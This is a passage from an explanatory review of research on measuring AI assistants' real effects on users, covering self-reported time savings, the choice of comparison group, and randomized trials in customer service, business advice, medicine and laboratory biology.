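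The result for people who reported saving over an hour a day is harder to explain, because an hour is more than a tenth of a normal working day. They may have overestimated the saving, or their employers may have kept the benefit. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that overestimation fully explains the result, because workers recognized that chatbots hadn't much affected their earnings. The study tests whether savings had reached people's pay, and its data end before newer coding agents arrived.

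Users may also be unaware of the extra work an assistant creates for their colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which tracks engineering teams' work. Individual developers' gains persisted in May 2026, but bugs per developer, incidents per pull request and time spent on reviews had grown several times faster. A developer could correctly report saving an hour without knowing that a colleague spent two hours checking her code.

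### Why people might overestimate the benefit

People may expect a tool to help simply because they were told it uses AI. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) tested this by asking 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse under three descriptions. In one, it was a plain mouse. In another, AI supposedly predicted and smoothed the cursor's movements, and in the third, it supposedly also read signals from the body through a sensor under the left hand. The mouse worked identically each time.

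The AI label led students to expect, before each round, that they would do better with the supposed AI than with the plain mouse. Their speed and accuracy didn't detectably differ between the two, and neither did their ratings of workload and usability afterwards.

METR's developers, by contrast, lowered their estimate of the time saved only from 24% to 20%, possibly because a developer works on a different problem each time, while a person clicking on targets sees every miss and repeats the same exercise under each description. The mouse study was also too small to detect a minor effect, and its participants never estimated how much the AI had helped. Von Felten and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with sham AI in which people did rate their performance higher afterwards, although it hadn't improved. People's expectations of AI probably survive using it only in some settings.

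People are also imperfect judges of their own performance without any AI. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), people played the end of several games of Othello, a board game in which the player with more discs wins. In the first game, 111 people had an AI assistant and 100 did not. Everyone played the later games without AI and then rated how successful they had been. The correlation between these ratings and the number of discs they had won was 0.41 in the group that had used AI and 0.43 in the other. Differences in performance therefore accounted for only about a sixth of the variation in ratings.

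The similar correlations don't rule out an effect of AI on self-assessment, because a correlation measures only how well ratings track performance within a group. It would stay the same if everyone in one group added a point to their rating. In the later games, the people who had used AI rated themselves higher, at 2.95 compared with 2.51 on a seven-point scale. They had won only 0.25 more discs per game, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These ratings measured how successful people felt once they no longer had AI help, so they don't directly show how people misjudge time while using an assistant.

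### Could a company correct for the error?

If people always overestimated their time savings by the same amount, a company could subtract that amount from their estimates. In METR's trial, developers estimated on average that AI had cut the time they needed by 20%, but the measured time rose by 19%, a gap of 39 percentage points. Given the confidence interval around the measured effect, the gap could be anywhere from 22 to 59 points, and uncertainty in the developers' average estimate would widen that range.

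It also isn't clear how to correct users' estimates, because two corrections that fit the trial perfectly can give different results for another user. In the trial, developers thought their tasks took 80% of the time they would have taken without AI, when they really took 119%. Suppose somebody says that AI makes her three times as fast, so that her tasks take 33% of the time. Adding the trial's difference of 39 points gives 72%, which would make her about 1.4 times as fast. Multiplying by the trial's ratio, 119 ÷ 80, gives about 50%, which would make her twice as fast.

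More studies could show which is closer, but in May 2026 METR knew of no other study that had collected both estimates and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. The error may also change as the tools change. If a better assistant had cut the developers' time by 20%, their belief that it had would have been correct. People who have heard about the trial may already lower their estimates, as METR's staff perhaps did, so a standard correction would adjust their answers twice.

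Users' estimates may still be useful for comparing tasks. In METR's trial, AI slowed developers less on tasks where they had forecast larger time savings, and the slowdown disappeared on tasks where they had expected AI to save at least a third of the time. The groups of tasks compared were small, so this result needs to be replicated. If it holds, a company could use its developers' forecasts to choose which tasks to try with AI first, but it couldn't add up those forecasts to find how many hours AI had saved.

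## What should an assistant be compared with?

People estimate how much time an assistant saves by imagining doing the same task without one. But people who don't use an assistant often get help elsewhere. Ana could have looked up sample cover letters on the web or booked a session with a careers adviser. Each option would give a different Y(0), her outcome without the assistant, and so a different effect of using the assistant. Suppose a hiring manager would give her letter 7 out of 10 if she wrote it with the assistant.

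| What Ana would otherwise do | Score without the assistant | Effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Write alone | 5 | +2 |
| Use web search | 6 | +1 |
| See a careers adviser | 8 | −1 |

Tappin argues that a chatbot's effect depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Similarly, a new drug can do better than a placebo but worse than the drug doctors already prescribe. In Tappin's view, no comparison is correct for every purpose, but many headlines and policies about AI are written without regard to which one a study used. For example, the experiments that compare a flattering assistant with a more critical one can't show how either compares with talking to a sympathetic spouse.

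### Therabot and the waiting list

Therabot is a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College developed to treat mental illness. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly gave 106 of them Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. At both four and eight weeks, symptoms had fallen significantly more in the Therabot group.

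The university's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), reported that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression. That figure measures change from the start of the trial, so it includes any recovery that would have happened without the chatbot. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, called the results comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". But the trial had no group that saw a therapist, so this comparison relies on studies of other patients. Heinz and colleagues call for a comparison with in-person therapy.

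In a letter published by MindSite News, *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, the chair of the Psychotherapy Action Network objected that the trial had compared Therabot with doing nothing. According to *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*, early trials often use undemanding comparisons, and stricter ones usually come later. But people on a waiting list may do worse than people offered nothing, because those who expect treatment soon may put off trying to get better by themselves.

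*The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) combined 333 trials of therapy with human support. Therapy reduced depression by 0.95 standard deviations compared with a waiting list, but by only 0.63 compared with usual care. The treated patients improved about as much in both kinds of trial, but the control groups improved by 0.37 standard deviations on waiting lists and 0.64 under usual care. Some of that difference may be a real benefit of usual care, which can include treatment, so 0.63 isn't simply a corrected version of 0.95.

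An experiment on problem drinkers separated the effect of being told to wait from the effect of treatment. Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013), in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, sent 185 people the same personalized feedback on their drinking. They told a random half that this was the treatment, and the other half that the treatment would come in four weeks. Four weeks later, 28% of the first group were drinking within safe limits, compared with 14% of the group told to wait. The researchers hadn't planned to use this measure, and the three they had planned showed no overall difference. But among people who had already started trying to cut down, those told to wait had about six more drinks a week than those told they had received the treatment.

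Trials of chatbots don't yet show clearly how much the choice of control group affects the measured benefit. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 trials and found an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations. The benefit was 0.20 standard deviations larger when the control group received nothing, or was on a waiting list, than when it received some other help. That difference was not statistically significant, but with so few trials, the true difference could still be as large as the one in ordinary therapy.

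A waiting list is still the right comparison for people who would otherwise be waiting for treatment. According to Dartmouth, there are 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider, and nearly three quarters of the Therabot group were receiving no other treatment. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* gives Britain's health service, where long waits are normal, as a case where a waiting list can be realistic. If a patient would wait six months for a therapist anyway, relieving any discouragement from the wait is part of a chatbot's possible benefit. For someone with no plans to seek treatment, the trial itself creates that discouragement, so counting its relief exaggerates the benefit.

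Many people might otherwise use a different chatbot. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned people to a therapy app called ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention for three weeks. On one scale of depression, ChatMind reduced symptoms by 0.47 standard deviations compared with no intervention, and ChatGPT reduced them by 0.44. Neither chatbot had a significant benefit on the other three measures, and the two didn't differ significantly on any measure. Someone deciding whether to pay for ChatMind would want to know its advantage over ChatGPT, which was close to zero, though a trial with only 147 participants could have missed a moderate advantage. The group with no intervention knew they would get ChatMind afterwards, so they too were effectively on a waiting list.

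### Loneliness

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes chatting with a companion chatbot, chatting with a stranger online, watching YouTube, or sitting without any device, person or pet. Participants rated their loneliness before and afterwards on a 100-point scale. It fell by 6.8 points with the chatbot, 7.1 with the stranger and 3.1 with YouTube, and rose by 4.9 among people who sat alone. The chatbot's estimated effect is therefore an 11.7-point reduction compared with sitting alone, a 3.7-point reduction compared with watching YouTube, and a 0.3-point increase compared with chatting with a stranger.

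| Chatbot compared with | Extra reduction in loneliness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting alone | 11.7 points | 7 to 16 |
| YouTube | 3.7 points | −1 to 8 |
| A stranger | −0.4 points | −7 to 6 |

Talking to the chatbot clearly worked better than sitting alone, though 4.9 points of the 11.7-point difference came from the people sitting alone getting lonelier. Few lonely people would choose to spend the time that way, so this comparison probably overstates how much the chatbot would help them. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot also worked better than YouTube, but on these figures that difference could be due to chance. The groups were too small to show that talking to the chatbot was as good as talking to a stranger.

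The researchers also excluded 305 of the 601 people they had recruited, mostly for failing a comprehension question after the activity. If an activity affected who passed, the remaining groups might no longer be comparable. The changes in loneliness remained significant when the researchers included the people who had failed that question.

In another experiment, people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. The control group only answered questions about loneliness and could spend the 15 minutes however they liked, which is closer to ordinary life than sitting alone. On four of the seven days, people who had just chatted were significantly less lonely than the control group.

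*Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial, with a different schedule, of 296 students in their first term at university. For two weeks, the students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only the students who texted another person were less lonely at the end. The chatbot improved students' mood more than journaling did, but it was no better at reducing loneliness.

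This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness straight after each chat. The new comparison is useful to a university choosing between a chatbot and a scheme that pairs up new students. It is less informative about students who would have neither, or people with fewer chances to meet anyone. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks chatbots could be more valuable for isolated elderly people. None of these experiments compared a chatbot with time spent with friends or family. Tappin suggests that such a comparison could make the chatbot look harmful.

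### Factual beliefs

People who ask a chatbot about politics or science could often have searched the web instead. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned Americans to use ChatGPT, use Google or get no help while answering questions about crime rates and vaccine safety. People with ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantially more than people with Google.

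*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with both web search and no research, using 1,147 people in Britain. Each person researched two of four topics, such as immigration and climate change, using either web search or one of three chatbots. The other two topics showed how beliefs changed without research. Research made people believe true statements more and false ones less, widening the gap in belief between the two by 0.26 on the study's scale. Using a chatbot instead of search changed that effect by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. That interval is wider than the range the researchers had decided in advance to call negligible, so a small difference remains possible.

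The chatbot group spent an average of 17.9 minutes on the research, compared with 19.8 for the search group. For someone who would otherwise have used search, the chatbot therefore saved about two minutes and added little or no knowledge. Someone who would never have looked into the subject gained the knowledge but spent about 18 minutes doing so.

Expert sources are a harder test. Tappin describes a 2026 review of experiments that compared chatbots, mostly versions of ChatGPT, with scientific information from bodies such as the World Health Organization. Chatbot users ended up with beliefs that were at least as accurate in some experiments and less accurate in others. Another study found that people were better at telling true headlines from false ones with fact-checks by human researchers than with fact-checks by ChatGPT, though the study used the old GPT-3.5 model and newer models may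 do better. These experiments also gave people the expert text, which they might not have found or read on their own. They show how a chatbot compares with a good source, which matters to a health agency deciding whether to send people to a chatbot or to its own website.

### Matching the comparison to the decision

| Compared with | Question it answers | Who most needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
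| No assistant or other help | Does using it improve on managing alone? | A user with no other help |
| The previous version | Did the update make it better? | A developer deciding whether to release it |
| Web search | Is it worth using instead of searching? | A user choosing between the two |
| A professional | Can it do the professional's job as well? | A patient who could see one, or a regulator checking a company's claims |
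| Whatever the person would otherwise have done | How much better or worse off are its users? | A regulator weighing overall harm and benefit, or a developer claiming to help people |

Developers can easily compare two versions of an assistant with an A/B test. But even if each version does better than the one before, that doesn't show that the latest is better than a web search. And if the control group in a trial also talks to an AI, the trial can't show whether either group would have done as well without one.

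Regulators may need to choose a comparison to decide whether a company has broken the law. The European Union's AI Act bans "manipulative or deceptive techniques" that lead people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover. Tappin could not find any explanation of what "otherwise" means in the Act or its guidelines. Suppose a chatbot uses deception to persuade a man to put his savings into a risky fund. Without any advice he would have left the money in the bank, but without the chatbot he would have followed an online influencer's advice and bought the same fund. The chatbot changed his decision if the comparison is with no advice, but not if it is with the influencer's advice.

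### What people would otherwise have done

To find the total benefit to users, each person's result has to be compared with what that person would really have done. Suppose that 100 people like Ana use the assistant. Without it, 50 would have written alone, 30 would have searched the web and 20 would have seen an adviser. If their letters would get the same scores as hers, the average effect is

0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.1 points

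A trial that compared the assistant with people writing without help would show a benefit of 2 points, nearly twice the real one, and a trial that compared it with advisers would make it seem that the assistant made everyone's letters worse.

In practice, researchers can't simply combine the results of separate trials in this way, because people who would see an adviser may differ from people who would write alone. Researchers also don't know what share of people would choose each alternative. In the survey by Luettgau and colleagues, taken just after Britain's 2024 election, 9% of people had used chatbots for political information in the previous four weeks, 29% had used web search and 54% had used television. These figures don't show what the chatbot users would have done without chatbots. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, such as time-use diaries, browsing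 records and experiments in which people give up a service for a while. But browsing records don't include phone calls to friends, and people may misremember what they used to do.

Researchers can avoid listing the alternatives if they withhold an assistant from some of its users and let them do whatever they like instead. But many of those users would open a competitor's assistant, so the trial would mostly measure how much better one product is than its rivals. Every company that ran such a trial could find an effect close to zero even if assistants as a whole helped people a great deal.

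Wide adoption also changes the alternatives. Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots with web search without AI, but search engines now often put AI summaries above their results. In Tappin's example, a friend who would once have answered the phone may be busy with their own chatbot.

Such changes can make an assistant look more useful without improving anyone's results. Suppose so many job seekers switch to the assistant that the careers advisers close their office. Without the assistant, the 20 people who would have seen an adviser would now write alone, so the average effect rises from 1.1 points to 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 points. The letters are only as good as before, and those 20 people have lost their best option. To detect that loss, researchers would need to know how job seekers fared while the office was open, or compare job seekers in this town with those in a town that still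 has an office.

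## What do randomized trials find while people have the assistant?

Researchers can give an assistant to a random group of people and measure how well they serve customers, treat patients or carry out experiments compared with the other participants. Such trials have found large gains, small gains, no detectable effect and occasional losses. The result depends heavily on the task, how skilled the user already is, and whether the user can tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers measured these results while people still had the assistant, so the same people might have done differently once it was gone.

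### Customer service

Customer service is easy to study because companies already time their chats and record whether the customer comes back. Earlier trials in customer support and business writing found that AI made people faster, with the largest gains among less skilled workers. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI also solves customers' problems.

In early 2024 the Chinese online retailer Alibaba randomly chose 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service agents to have an AI assistant for four weeks. All of them had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen models, drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The other agents had only their usual tools, including a library of ready-made replies.

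| Outcome | Typical level | Effect of having the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | 8.2% shorter |
| Length of the chat | 466 seconds | 1.1% shorter |
| Customer's rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.46 | 0.042 higher |
| Customers giving a 1 or 2 | 35% | 1.2 percentage points lower |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | 38% | no significant change |

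The first four effects were statistically significant. They were small partly because agents used the drafts in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the drafts in every chat would have raised ratings by 0.18 points, but the estimated change in repeat contacts was still not statistically significant.

Customers rated the service slightly higher, although agents apparently solved no more of their problems. The assistant didn't change Alibaba's rules limiting what an agent could offer. The higher ratings had some basis, since customers got faster replies, wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures as evidence.

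The researchers also divided the agents into fifths according to their ratings in the four weeks before the trial.

| Agents' earlier ratings | Change in rating | Change in repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 | not significant |
| Second | +0.19 | not significant |
| Third | +0.08 | not significant |
| Fourth | not significant | not significant |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 | +0.9 percentage points |

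These figures probably exaggerate the differences. If the effect in the fourth group was about zero, the five changes in rating average about 0.16, nearly four times the overall gain of 0.042. Agents with unusually bad ratings one month tend to improve the next, and those with unusually good ratings tend to decline, with or without AI. Comparing agents only with others in the same fifth would correct for this, but Ni and colleagues describe adjusting only for daily changes common to all agents.

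Other records suggest that the loss among the best agents was at least partly real. When they used the assistant, they took 8.6% longer to reply, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and the best ones spent more time away from each chat when they used the drafts. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked well. Blind trust in the AI is a less likely explanation, because the best agents used it about half as often as the weakest ones.

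The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a similar experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas, with 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations. Agents with AI suggestions replied 22% faster, and the estimated time saving for a brand-new agent was about 70%. Messages from customers who wanted to cancel a subscription became noticeably more positive, because the AI helped agents find out why they wanted to leave and suggest alternatives. Messages from customers complaining again about problems that no reply could fix, such as recurring delivery problems, barely changed. The article's number shows that the journal received it in 2022, so the AI predates most assistants people use today.

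### Office work and business advice

Microsoft has tested Copilot, the assistant in its office software, on a large scale. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Microsoft, report that among more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, those who used it spent half an hour less each week reading email and finished documents 12% faster. A later paper, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), covers 7,137 workers, half of whom received Copilot between September 2023 and October 2024. It again found that people finished documents faster, but time in meetings didn't significantly change. A worker can choose to skim an email, but shortening a meeting requires everyone's agreement. These results measure time, and saving it is a benefit only if the emails and documents still served their purpose.

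In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 640 Kenyan business owners to receive either a GPT-4-based adviser they could message on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. The researchers combined the revenues and profits that owners reported over the next two months into one index. The adviser's estimated average effect on this index was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16.

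The average combines different results for stronger and weaker businesses. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. In customer service, by contrast, weaker workers gained more than stronger ones.

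The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions and had to decide which to follow. Owners of weaker businesses were especially likely to cut prices and spend more on advertising, which can easily lose money. Owners of stronger businesses picked changes that suited their business, such as a new source of power for blackouts or a detergent that car-wash customers wanted. At Alibaba, by contrast, a new agent could often send the AI's draft unchanged, so the AI supplied the judgment the agent lacked.

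Telling people exactly how to use an assistant doesn't necessarily help. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) studied 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Copilot. Pairs who had to follow a set procedure for using it together produced fewer and worse documents than pairs who worked as they liked. Technical problems kept many of them from following the procedure, and the two groups worked at different times of day, so this is weak evidence about the procedure. Since everyone had Copilot, the experiment also can't show whether Copilot helped.

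### Why a model's own score doesn't predict its effect

Written medical questions are easy for an assistant because somebody has already collected the relevant facts. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 students diagnosed written cases. Students with an AI model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. After adjustment, their odds of being right were 7 times as high, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 14.4. In one case involving a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with AI got the diagnosis and none of the others did.

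*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) found no measurable benefit from giving members of the public an AI assistant. In the trial, 1,298 participants read descriptions of medical problems and decided what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some used one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used any source they liked.

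| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group on either measure. They often left out important details when they described the problem. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, but often alongside other possibilities, and many people didn't pick it out. The participants were reading about an invented patient. Real patients can feel their own symptoms, but they may not know which ones a doctor would ask about.

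Somebody deciding how urgently a patient needs care has to work out what to ask next and when to stop asking. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that medical benchmarks leave this out because they supply complete histories assembled by experts. The information available also affects which mistakes a model makes. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six newer models on 60 written cases. When a case included further data as well as symptoms, the models overstated the urgency 76 times and understated it 34 times. With symptoms alone, which is what a person at home usually has, they overstated it 94 times and understated it 103 times.

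A simple formula separates the model's accuracy from the other things that determine its effect. Suppose that:

- u is the share of cases the user would get right alone
- m is the share the model gets right, given what the user actually types
- c is the chance that a user who was wrong accepts the model's correct answer
- w is the chance that a user who was right switches to the model's wrong answer

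If the user and the model tend to make mistakes on unrelated cases, then

effect on the user's accuracy = m(1 − u)c − (1 − m)uw

The first term counts the errors the model corrects, and the second counts the errors it introduces. A benchmark estimates only m, and only for users who describe the case completely. In each row below, the model would score 90% on such a benchmark.

| User | u | m | c | w | Effect |
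|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who describes everything | 50% | 90% | 40% | 40% | +16 points |
| Novice who leaves out key facts | 50% | 60% | 40% | 40% | +4 points |
| The same, but good at checking answers | 50% | 60% | 80% | 10% | +22 points |
| Expert who describes everything | 90% | 90% | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

The expert gains nothing because the model introduces as many errors as it corrects. An expert who is as accurate as the model benefits only by accepting its right answers more often than its wrong ones. The novice who leaves out key facts but checks answers well gains more than the novice who describes everything, despite getting worse answers from the model.

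Experts don't always catch a model's mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each worked through 16 questions about skin disease. The model made them more accurate overall, but they also relied on some of its wrong answers. The researchers had not warned them that some answers would be wrong. Farach and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone, except when creating content.

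### Clinicians and their patients

A clinician knows which symptoms matter, so less information should be lost before it reaches the model. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested an assistant for clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The researchers randomly gave 52 of 103 officers the assistant, which read their notes during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes. It used the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in May 2025.

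The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Researchers telephoned patients, and a panel of doctors judged each case without knowing whether the officer had AI. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 329 patients and officers without it saw 24.

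The adjusted estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range: 13 fewer to 1 more). The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, but not a modest benefit. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, which fits the lack of a clear difference in their health.

Reviewers of the officers' notes saw a much clearer improvement. The odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with AI (95% interval 25% to 134%). An earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same clinics also found fewer errors with a nearly identical tool. These improvements may be real but too small to show up in patients' health within two weeks, especially since about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure anyway. Or the AI may have improved the notes more than the care.

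Evidence from Nigeria supports the second explanation. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics wrote a care plan for each patient, read an AI model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient and later judged both versions without knowing which was which. The researchers didn't randomize access to AI, but each pair of plans came from the same worker and concerned the same patient. The study ran from January to May 2025 and included 660 visits. The labels on the two plans were properly randomized for 491 of those visits.

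The health workers overwhelmingly found the AI's comments helpful and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Laboratory tests also gave mixed results. The AI led workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests, but also to add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. Somebody who reads only the notes can judge whether a plan fits them, but can't see a symptom the health worker missed. The AI also had only the notes. Giving it the symptoms the physician had recorded improved its advice, but closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physician's.

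Clinicians in these studies also had trouble deciding which advice to take. The Nigerian health workers followed about a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. In Kenya, a panel reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings and judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed it completely in only 20% of cases, and the panel thought their decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 72%. Clinicians also sometimes follow harmful advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* cites a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which the AI gave harmful advice in 7.8% of visits, and clinicians at least partly adopted it in 59% of those. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

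### Patients who ask before they see a doctor

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested giving patients a medical chatbot to prepare for appointments at a large public hospital in China's Sichuan province in June and early July 2025. When patients booked online, they were randomly assigned to receive a link to the chatbot or no link. The analysis covers 11,666 visits, and patients who received a link used the chatbot before 17% of their visits.

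| Outcome | Typical level | Effect of offering the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a prescription | 87% | −4.6 percentage points |
| Visits with a diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points |
| Return visits within two weeks | – | −1.2 points, marginally significant |

Most patients ignored the link. If the offer had no effect on them, it reduced prescriptions among those who used the link by about 27 points (4.6 ÷ 0.17).

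The changes match the chatbot's advice. When it mentioned antibiotics, it added a warning 88% of the time, but it recommended tests without reservation 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to fear of liability among developers, who can face blame for a harmful drug but don't pay for an unnecessary test. Doctors in China often prescribe too many antibiotics, so some patients probably benefited from getting fewer drugs, but others may have missed a drug they needed. The researchers don't calculate the overall effect on patients' welfare. Return visits are also an imperfect measure of health, because a patient may stay away after recovering or after losing confidence in the hospital.

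Patients offered the chatbot were less satisfied with their visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on prescriptions, because only 13% of patients answered the survey and the response rate was lower among those offered the chatbot. Lower satisfaction also doesn't necessarily mean worse care, since a patient who expects a test and leaves with an unwanted prescription may be unhappy even if the doctor was right.

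### Laboratory work

Laboratory tasks require physical skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI could help beginners acquire skills that might be misused to make a dangerous virus. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

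The main outcome was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have greatly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

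The individual tasks showed some signs of a benefit. With AI, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

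The same models had outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks. But experts write those questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognize a wrong answer. People with AI submitted their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things, because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

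Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Experience seems to have moved users' opinions towards the measured result. In METR's coding trial, by contrast, developers still thought AI had saved them time after it had slowed them down, perhaps because lost time is easier to overlook than a failed experiment.

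### How far the results apply to newer models

Most of these trials used models from 2023 to mid-2025, and current models are far more capable. Whether a better model would change a result depends on what limited the benefit. The last column below is a judgment, because none of the trials compared older models with newer ones.

| Trial | Models | Main limit on the benefit | Would a better model help? |
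|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Qwen, early 2024 | Company rules on what agents could offer | Not with repeat contacts, unless the rules changed |
| Otis and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 | Owners had to choose among many suggestions | Probably, if it learned more about each business first |
| Bean and colleagues | Three models from 2024 | Missing details and overlooked suggestions | Probably, if it asked for the details |
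| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o, May 2025 | Officers often didn't follow good advice | Only partly |
| Chen and colleagues | Medical chatbot, mid-2025 | Advice that favoured tests over drugs | Only if developers changed its advice |
| Hong and colleagues | Leading models, mid-2025 | Wrong sequences and materials, and a lack of physical skill | Yes with the first, less with the second |

The formula shows roughly how much accuracy alone can help. For the novice who describes everything, raising the model's accuracy from 90% to 99% increases the benefit from 16 points to about 20. If the model stays at 90% but the novice accepts its correct answers 80% of the time instead of 40%, the benefit increases to 34 points. A newer model might improve both accuracy and acceptance, for example by explaining its answer so that the user can check it. But a more persuasive model could also make people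 accept more of its wrong answers.

Trials have an especially hard time keeping up with new models when outcomes take long to appear. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera, 2026) is a registered trial that will measure sales, profits and employment at 600 small firms. The final survey is due in 2027, and by then the firms may be able to use much better models than the one in the trial.

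## Does the benefit last after the conversation ends?

People often need the benefit of an AI assistant to last after they stop using it. A student who revised with ChatGPT sits the exam without it, and someone who felt better after chatting with a companion bot still has to get through the following week. An assistant that improves people's immediate results can improve, worsen or have no effect on their later ones, so a trial that ends when people close the chat may miss the effect that matters most to them.

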